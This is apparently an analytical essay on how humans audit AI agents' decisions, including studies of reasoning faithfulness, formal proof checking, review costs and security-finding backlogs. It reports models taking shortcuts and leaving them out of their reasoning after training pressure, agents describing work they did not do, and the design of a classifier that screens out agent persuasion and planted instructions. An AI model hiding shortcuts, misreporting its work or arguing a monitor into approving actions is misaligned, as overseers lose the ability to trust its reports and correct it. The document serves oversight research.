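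A reviewer can fully answer only one of these questions from the record, where the change came from, because the record identifies the agent, the model and the task the agent received. The reviewer can partly answer nine others. For example, the record shows which edits the agent tried and then reversed, but not a better solution that the agent never considered. It shows which tests the agent ran after its last edit and whether they were the project's own or written by the agent, but the reviewer still has to judge whether a passed test exercised the change. The record also lists search results that the agent never opened, where a reviewer may find evidence it ignored.

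Finally, the reviewer needs specialised expertise, and the record does not help with that at all. In the interviews by Suh and colleagues, expertise exposed the wrong condition in the code.

A record is also more reliable than an agent's description of its own work. Estes and colleagues cite a study of 23,247 code changes by agents, in which the most common inconsistency was that the agent described work that did not appear in the code. They propose giving reviewers a short summary that links every item to a step in the record and labels any reasoning as the agent's own explanation. A program would check that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text, but not whether the claims in that step are true. The proposal is untested, but they plan an experiment to measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, which the Atlas study did not measure.

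### Does sound review require reconstruction?

These studies assume that reviewers need to understand how a system reached its result. The argument for that assumption has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a sound review, the reviewer has good grounds for accepting or rejecting the result.
2. The only good grounds for accepting a result are the ones that led to it.
3. A reviewer who took no part in the work has to find out afterwards what led to the result.
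4. A sound review therefore requires reconstruction.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because someone who approves a result without grounds is not checking it. The third is also plausible, although a short decision with a clear record may be easy to work out.

The second premise is the weak one. The reviewer who looked up the Welsh weather had good grounds for the roof payment that were different from the agent's. A defender of the argument could reply that this reviewer redid the whole job, which is possible for a small claim but not for work that took an agent days or that no person could do. A reviewer of difficult work would therefore have to follow the agent's reasoning. Mathematics now offers a test of that reply.

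### Proofs checked by computer

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively against the basic rules of logic, in practice by a computer (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 an AI system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

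The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's AI system had a complete proof on the third day of a run and that Lean accepted it. Outside experts read the proof afterwards.

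Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he has not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believes the proof because Lean has certified it and other experts have gone over it and understood it. The second reason depends on those experts having reconstructed the reasoning.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a cleaner test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of it, found with Anthropic's models, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Aaronson predicts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the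 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians will probably take years to reconstruct those ideas for themselves.

The second premise is therefore false even for very difficult work. The mathematicians had excellent grounds for accepting the result that did not depend on following the reasoning. They also didn't need to know how the AI system found the proof. It may have guessed or tried thousands of dead ends, but a proof is valid if each step follows from the ones before. The written proof contains its whole justification, and a computer can check it.

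Mathematicians still want to understand the proof because they hope to use its ideas elsewhere. An insurer deciding whether to trust an agent with future claims is in a similar position, because it cannot learn enough about the agent's method from one correct result.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The resulting statement looks right at first glance, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

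Lean would reject any proof of that false statement, so this mistake would be caught. A statement that is true but weaker than the one intended is more dangerous, because a correct proof of it will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

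Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. An AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major result in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most intricate ones. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already vetted the formal version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

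People also have to trust the checker. Aaronson notes that past errors in Lean allowed proofs that 0 equals 1. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checking programs written in different languages. Two of these came with formal proofs that they could not accept a false proof.

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct statement. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, a computer scientist told his many online followers that the dream of quantum supremacy, in which quantum computers far outperform ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of advantage, which he had never expected to exist, and does not affect the best-known quantum algorithms.

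### Why most office decisions have no such checker

An insurer could write part of its policy in a formal language. Under one such rule, it might have to pay for repairs if a gust exceeded 55 miles per hour, the roof was in good repair and the gust caused the damage. The insurer could then use Lean to prove that the £2,400 payment follows from those three facts and the price of the work. The proof would work just as well if those inputs were false, for instance if the gust reading came from the wrong Newport or the invoice was forged.

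The difficulty is establishing the facts and deciding what "good repair" means. Experts can vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis once for everyone, but each insurance claim has its own facts, and some customers have a reason to misstate them. Faster AI has made formal proofs easy to write, but it does not remove this difficulty.

Software can check some parts of office decisions, such as sums, dates and policy numbers. Reviewers can also confirm some facts from independent sources without following the system's reasoning, as with the Welsh weather. These checks leave less to reconstruct. But where no independent check can settle a point, the reviewer still has to examine how the system settled it, so the argument holds for those points.

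An audited track record cannot replace that examination. If audits show that an agent is right in 98% of cases, an insurer has some reason to accept its next recommendation. But that reason applies equally to the 2% of recommendations that are wrong, so the figure cannot help a reviewer find them.

The reviewer has to retrace only part of what the agent did. If the agent decided from two photographs that the roof was in good repair, the payment depends on that judgement, so the reviewer has to look at the photographs. The reviewer can get the wind speed from the weather service, and the order of the agent's searches makes no difference to the roof claim.

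## Whether the machine's written reasoning can be relied on

An AI agent that judges a roof to be in good repair has usually written some reasoning about the roof before answering. Reading that reasoning is the closest substitute a reviewer has for having taken part in the decision. It could replace taking part if the text reflects what drove the decision, the reviewer reads it correctly, and reading it improves the reviewer's verdict.

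Each of these conditions can fail on its own. Suppose the agent's text on the roof claim mentions the photographs, the age of the house and the weather, and then recommends payment. The agent may have followed an instruction to pay small claims quickly, which the text doesn't mention. Or the text may be complete, but the reviewer assumes that the agent based its recommendation on the photographs when it was based on the age of the house. Or the reviewer may understand what the agent did, find it reasonable, and approve the payment without opening the photograph that shows moss under the slipped tiles.

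### What models leave out

Researchers cannot directly observe what led a model to its answer, so they change the question and see whether the answer changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions that a model has already answered. The researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is chosen at random from the options the model did not pick. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the professor.

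*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers that a hint had influenced (7,161 of 10,276). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models from the same company can differ widely, as DeepSeek's older R1 reached only 74.8%. The figures also depend on how the answers are judged. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was 84.9% when Anthropic's Sonnet was the judge and 94.7% under a different procedure. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the corresponding rates were 81.0% and 71.9%.

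Suppose an irrelevant note in the file changes an agent's decision in 100 of 1,000 claims, and the agent's written reasoning mentions the note in 70 of those cases and in no others. In those 70 cases, the reviewer knows what to check. Among the other 930 claims, the note changed 30 decisions, so when the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the chance that it changed the decision falls from 10% to about 3%. If the agent mentioned the note in only 40 of the 100 cases, that chance would still be about 6%.

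Reasoning text that doesn't mention a hint can still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such text can be faithful, and that searching for particular words can mislead researchers. An agent might correctly report that it compared the invoice with the photographs, but leave out the note that made it suspicious of the invoice. The reviewer would still want to know about the note, because it may be the weakest part of the decision.

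### A penalty that reached the reasoning text

Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

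Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text during the run. But features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have left about 11 unmentioned at first and about 46 later, so the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect how much the model wrote about shortcuts, not how many it disclosed. Anyone who judged the run by how often the subject came up would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the number of shortcuts had grown.

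Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, but it fits Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training removes the errors people can see and leaves the hidden ones. Dragan and Popa give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

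An insurer could unintentionally train its agent to leave doubts out of its written reasoning. This may happen if reviewers reject recommendations whenever the agent expresses a doubt, and the insurer trains the agent on their decisions. The reasoning would then become less useful to the reviewers.

Models also differ in how far they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

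### The sentence-removal experiment

People can misread even a complete account of a machine's reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones.

The researchers had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school arithmetic problems. They picked a target sentence in the reasoning text and deleted one earlier sentence. The model then wrote the target sentence again, with its settings fixed so that only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted one had influenced the target. A separate AI model compared the meanings, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

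They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the reasoning text up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. All 80 participants had a university degree, and the higher-scoring half earned a bonus.

On average, participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant reached 48%. People who thought longer about a question did no better on it, and neither did those who used AI more often. Pooling the answers helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct 40% of the time.

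In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and participants had to choose among these four:

| Option | Earlier sentence in the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
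| C | A remark about breaking the problem down step by step |
| D | A remark about first understanding the components |

The correct answer is C. Without it, the model began to plan its next step instead of listing the facts. B looks like the answer because it is the only option that contains the figure of 60 metres, but when the researchers deleted B, the meaning of the target did not change, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the problem itself.

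In another question, the model works out that 16 glasses cost $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" This expression of doubt depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see". When the researchers removed them, the model went straight to stating the total. Most participants thought an earlier calculation of the discount had prompted the doubt, and a reader could hardly have guessed that it depended on such a phrase.

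### What the experiment leaves open

The deletion test shows what made a model write a particular sentence where it did, including its choices of style and order. Someone checking the 540 metres only needs to know whether 60 metres is the right figure, so B is the sentence to compare with the problem. The test can also miss an influence when the same fact appears twice, because the model can use the other copy.

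The results are therefore more serious for a reviewer who wants to know why an agent did something, for instance to predict whether it will do the same on the next claim, than for one looking for a mistake in a single claim. Levy and colleagues did not ask anyone to find a mistake, and the models had solved all the problems correctly.

The problems were deliberately easy so that participants could concentrate on how the sentences were connected. Reasoning about harder problems might have clearer connections, if each step needs a result from an earlier one, or it might have more connections than a reader can follow. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing, so the average of 29% is a poor predictor of how they would score on a third model's texts.

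### Does reading it improve the verdict?

A reviewer could misunderstand how a model works and still make better decisions after reading what it writes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) with people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check the answer themselves. The participants had finished secondary school, and the questions came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

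The researchers formed five groups of about 25 people each and varied what the groups saw alongside the answer. One group read a summary of the reasoning text because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show their users summaries instead of the full text.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
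| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures only partly support this. The full text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones about the same. Their conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

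People who read the full text still rejected no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, although catching wrong answers is a reviewer's main job. People who saw arguments for and against did best at this. However, each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

Participants were also poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they found the full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The one-sided argument got their highest ratings for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards.

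*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a related pattern among people who read flawed reasoning. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who trusted the reasoning more detected fewer errors. Trust may have made them less likely to notice errors, or missing the errors may have given them less reason to distrust the text. But a claims reviewer who already thinks a customer deserves the money should check the model's reasoning especially carefully when it recommends payment.

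### Explanations that make checking easier

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that helps explain such results. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Lim and colleagues also cite evidence that people verify an answer only when it takes little enough effort.

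In the roof claim, for example, if the agent writes that gusts reached 62 miles per hour in Newport on the Isle of Wight, the reviewer can see from the customer's address that this is the wrong town. If it writes that the damage is "consistent with a well-maintained roof", which may sound more like an explanation, the reviewer learns only the agent's opinion and still has to study the photographs. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues often had the same problem, because they did not know enough physics or chemistry to check the steps.

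*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI answers against a document. One showed relevant passages from the document, and the other showed an explanation written by an AI model. Both made checking more efficient than using the document alone, without lowering overall accuracy. But people relied on the AI's answers more and caught fewer of its errors when they saw the explanations, and they relied on the answers less when they saw the passages.

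Accuracy was somewhat lower with either aid than with the document alone when the answer was a list or a summary that drew on several parts of the document. Passages are probably less useful when the AI combined them wrongly or left something out. A reviewer checking an agent's conclusion that a customer took "reasonable care" would have the same difficulty, because no single passage is enough to establish it.

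### Why Anthropic hides the agent's words from its classifier

The classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's riskier actions sees only the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by arguing that the user had implicitly approved an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

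The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test set of overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic does not give the size of the drop or separate the effects of the two additions. It thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. Removing the user's messages as well further reduced the number of dangerous actions the classifier missed, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

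Human reviewers may have the same weakness. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues accepted slightly more wrong answers when they read an argument for them. A reviewer with two minutes for a file would also benefit from a shorter argument.

The classifier has to decide from the text it receives, but a human reviewer can ask the user what they meant or open the original file. The reviewer can therefore treat an agent's doubtful statement as a reason to investigate. This advantage disappears if the reviewer has no time to investigate or no access to the evidence.

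The two kinds of reviewer also answer different questions. Anthropic's classifier decides whether the user authorised an action, and nothing the agent writes can create that permission. A claims reviewer decides whether a roof was in good repair, partly from the photographs and weather records the agent retrieved. If all the tool results were removed, the reviewer could not see that the agent had used the wrong Newport.

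Even the classifier loses some useful information. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job in a search or invented it. Anthropic accepts this loss in return for better protection against planted instructions. A claims office that receives few hostile documents might reasonably make the opposite choice.

### Errors that readers can still find

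Supporters of reasoning text can accept that it is incomplete and still argue that it exposes errors reviewers would otherwise miss. Even at the end of Google's penalised training run, almost two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning text, and hiding the text would have hidden these from reviewers.

Lim and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They planted single errors in some of GPT-5's short reasoning texts on arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and asked 50 people to find them. Each error was either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. People reading plain step-by-step text identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound texts.

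This is compatible with the near-chance results of Levy and colleagues. A reader who sees that a model has written 3 × 60 = 160 can spot the error with arithmetic alone, without knowing which earlier sentence prompted the calculation or even whether the model used it to reach its answer.

The format of the text also mattered. When the model set out a plan and then carried it out, people found only 57.1% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound texts. Yet this was the most popular format, chosen by 26% of participants, compared with 22% for plain steps. The exact percentages are uncertain because each person saw each format only once in this part of the experiment. Still, an office that chose a format based on its reviewers' preferences could choose a worse one.

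The planted errors all appeared in the text. Readers are worse at noticing a missing step, and *Critical or Compliant?* suggests that they may supply the missing premise themselves without realising it. If an agent writes "The house is ten years old, so the roof is in good repair", a reader can easily fill in that roofs usually last longer than ten years and move on, even though the policy depends on the condition of this particular roof.

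Anthropic regards monitoring an agent's reasoning text as a complement to the classifier, because an agent might take a series of harmless-looking steps and reveal their purpose only in its reasoning. If an agent conceals its reasons, the classifier can still block the action itself.

A visible error therefore gives a reviewer a better reason to reject a decision than a text without one gives to approve it. Anyone can confirm that a text refers to the wrong Newport. But an agent may have relied on something it did not mention, so the reviewer still needs to look at the photographs even when the text contains no errors. The reviewer also has to read the sentence that contains an error to find it. The texts in the experiment by Lim and colleagues had about four steps, while an agent that has worked for several hours may leave hundreds.

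## What it costs to check a decision

A reviewer who reads everything an agent leaves behind may spend more on checking a decision than the decision is worth. The audit cost of a decision is the time and money it takes to check it to a stated standard, and it can vary greatly with the standard. In the roof claim, confirming that the items on the invoice add up to £2,400 takes seconds, but confirming that the roof was in good repair before the storm may take a surveyor half a day.

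### Checking compared with doing the work again

Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to decide a claim from scratch. A reviewer can check the machine's decision in 20 minutes, but rejects one in four, and someone then decides those from scratch. The average claim takes 20 + 60/4 = 35 minutes of human time, so the machine saves 25. If the check took 45 minutes, the average would be 60 and the machine would save nothing. If the task takes time T and reviewers reject a share r of the machine's results, a check must take less than (1 − r) × T to save time.

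Checking takes little effort when a result comes with its own proof. Software can re-add a column of figures or rerun a test suite, a set of automatic checks that a program has to pass. Finding a security flaw in a program may take a long search, but a report of one is quick to confirm if it includes a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack the program. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, who calls such a report "basically job done for an engineer". Checking with a test suite takes little effort partly because the suite finds only the kinds of error its writers thought to test for.

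Checking a decision takes almost as much work as redoing it when the reviewer has to confirm that nothing is missing. If an agent reports that a customer has made no earlier claims for the same roof, a single old claim proves it wrong. The reviewer has to repeat the search to confirm that the agent is right, so approving a good decision can take more work than rejecting a bad one.

The effort of checking also depends on what the checker knows. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect programs against AI agents that hunt for flaws. The defender adds decoys, pieces of code that look dangerous but run only under a condition that no input can meet. One such condition requires a number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by a large number N. The defender made N by multiplying two secret primes, and can use them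 to confirm quickly that no such number exists. For an attacker who knows only N and the remainder, confirming this is computationally hard. An AI agent that records where it found each fact can similarly spare a reviewer a long search.

In 300 runs by AI agents looking for flaws, checking a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as many resources as forming the suspicion. Because AI agents did the checking, slow human reading cannot be the only reason that checking takes more resources than proposing. In an average run, the agents suspected 32 flaws and started checking 24. They abandoned 63% of the checks they started. When decoys were present, agents with the same budget found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws.

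### When a review pays for itself

A review saves money on average if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, catching an error avoids a loss of $5,000, and a check costs $15 (20 minutes at $45 an hour). Without review, errors cost an average of $100 per decision. A reviewer who catches 90% of them saves an average of $90 per decision, while one who catches 10% saves only $10, which is $5 less than the check costs. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 15% of errors. Both reviewers approve nearly everything, since the first correctly rejects 18 decisions in 1,000 and the second correctly rejects 2.

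Under this condition, escalation can be worthwhile even with poor reviewers. If the machine is wrong on 25% of the cases it escalates, the reviewer who catches 10% of errors saves $125 per case. If it is wrong on only 0.2% of its most confident decisions, errors cost an average of $10 per decision, so a $15 check loses money even if the reviewer catches every error.

It also helps to decide how thorough a check should be. Suppose spending $30 on each check instead of $15 raises d from 0.6 to 0.9. The extra $15 saves $30. If a further $15 raises d only to 0.95, it saves $5 and is not worth spending.

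False alarms add another cost. If f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct decision and F is the cost of doing so, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F.

Correct decisions greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can be expensive. If the reviewer who catches 90% of errors also rejects 5% of correct decisions, they catch 18 errors and raise 49 false alarms in 1,000 decisions. At $400 each in delay and extra work, the false alarms reduce the average gain from $75 to $55.40 per decision and raise the catch rate needed to break even from 15% to about 35%. If each false alarm cost $1,600, the company would lose money even with this reviewer.

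Whether a check is worth its cost depends on whose losses count. When an insurer wrongly refuses a $5,000 claim, it keeps the money and the customer bears the loss. An insurer that counts only its own losses could therefore conclude that checking refusals is never worth the money, which is one reason for the law to require such checks. A review can also be useful beyond the claim being checked. An insurer that discovers its agent has been confusing two towns can prevent errors in many later claims.

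### An audit of 20 research runs

Few studies report how long a careful check takes. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web over many steps and write a report. Two professional annotators independently went through the same 20 runs. Each run had about 155 actions and 286 claims, which made roughly 8,800 items across all 20. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours.

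Checking an agent's run thoroughly takes between 1¼ and 2½ hours. Similarly, most of the researchers interviewed by Suh and colleagues spent an hour or more making sense of a run. Such agents can finish in minutes work that used to take people substantial effort, so a thorough check can take far longer than the run itself.

Even this figure is low for a full audit. The annotators were checking the output of an automated evaluator, which had already divided each run into items and judged them. Ten or twenty seconds is rarely enough to read a source and decide whether it supports a claim. At two minutes per item, one run would take nearly 15 hours.

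The annotators' agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. In the first round, they found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed. The researchers used the results to improve the evaluator's instructions, and the share fell to about 46% in the second round and 4% in the third.

If each of the two annotators spent 25 to 50 hours on each round, the three rounds took 150 to 300 hours, plus the discussions. If the evaluator then checked 1,000 later runs alone, that would average 9 to 18 minutes of human time per run. But the researchers refined the evaluator on the same 20 runs they used to measure its improvement, so it may do worse on new ones.

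### Nearly 38,000 possible software flaws

The largest public example of a review backlog comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software. Part of the project covers open-source programs, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

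| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reports sent to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about 17% of the findings. They reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic calls this human work "the rate limiting step". In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had reported over 29,000 findings and approximately 6,000 reviews. Less than four weeks later, the models had added almost 9,000 findings, while the number of reviews had risen by only a few hundred.

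Fixes are further behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the dashboard shows 629 fixes. The dashboard includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, while the count of 217 covers only findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws.

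Checking is only part of the explanation. A maintainer who accepts a report still has to write a fix, test it and release it. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, and reported that some maintainers had asked for fewer reports because they needed more time. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw is too minor to fix, or fix it without Anthropic noticing.

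Many of the reports were also new. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries became public between 8 September and 2 November. Delay creates more work, because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 over the same period. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

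Anthropic has responded to the bottleneck by moving some of the checking to maintainers. Those who sign up for its OSS Scanner service receive reports that no person has reviewed. In a test of an early version, professional security testers assessed 97 findings rated as serious, and Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and 1 was invalid. Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports its maintainer had analysed, 19 did not describe security flaws and 6 described minor ones, so an average error rate from 48 projects was a poor guide to p for curl.

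Maintainers can't rely on the model's estimate of L either. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical severity. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were high or critical. A maintainer who starts with the highest ratings will often spend scarce time on less serious problems.

KIberblick also runs a much smaller search for flaws, and it checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. KIberblick reported these figures itself, and its projects may differ from Anthropic's, but the figures are consistent with its argument that checking first leads to fewer, more useful reports.

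### How long code review takes

Software teams have the most data on how review changes when AI produces more work. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports figures from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a code review rose by 441.5%, and the number of changes that entered a program without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros sells into this market. He attributes part of the delay to teams usually discarding an agent's reasoning, which leaves reviewers to work out what a change was for.

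Another measure shows a much smaller effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. However, a round may take longer than before, and changes by agents tend to be larger.

Studies of public projects disagree about how often people review agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, although a maintainer can look at a change without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. But 40.1% of the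 agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

None of these figures directly measures how much work an audit takes, because they do not include how many minutes a reviewer worked on a change or what standard the review met. They are better evidence that reviewers are struggling to keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. They did so after ten months, but demand for review outgrew capacity, and code review moved from people to automated tools.

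*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates developers' difficulty with the volume of reviews. The study can't rule out that AI helps, because the developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to adopt it.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it had a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. They did not reject changes simply because AI had written them. The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change lacks these features. The person submitting the change avoids this work, so they have little reason to submit fewer changes.

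### When output grows and reviewer hours do not

A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and needs 20 minutes per decision can check 120 decisions a week. The table shows what happens as the machine produces more decisions.

| Decisions per week | Added to the backlog each week | Time for each if the reviewer checks them all | Share left unchecked at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 24 minutes | 0% |
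| 150 | 30 | 16 minutes | 20% |
| 200 | 80 | 12 minutes | 40% |

At 150 decisions a week, the backlog reaches 300 after ten weeks, and a new decision waits two and a half weeks. The reviewer can avoid the backlog by working faster, which probably lowers d, or by leaving some decisions unchecked.

Waiting times start to grow before the reviewer is overloaded. If decisions arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to completion, in weeks, as 1 divided by the difference between weekly capacity and weekly arrivals. At 100 decisions a week, that is 2 working hours, and at 115 it is 8. A 15% rise in output quadruples the delay, although the reviewer still spends 20 minutes on each decision. Much of the increase that Faros measured could therefore be waiting time.

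In the earlier example, the company should hire help. Checking the 30 extra decisions each week takes 10 hours and costs $450, and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would save $2,700. A backlog can persist even when review saves more than it costs, because skilled reviewers are hard to find or because someone else bears the losses from errors.

### Too many actions, or arguments too hard to judge

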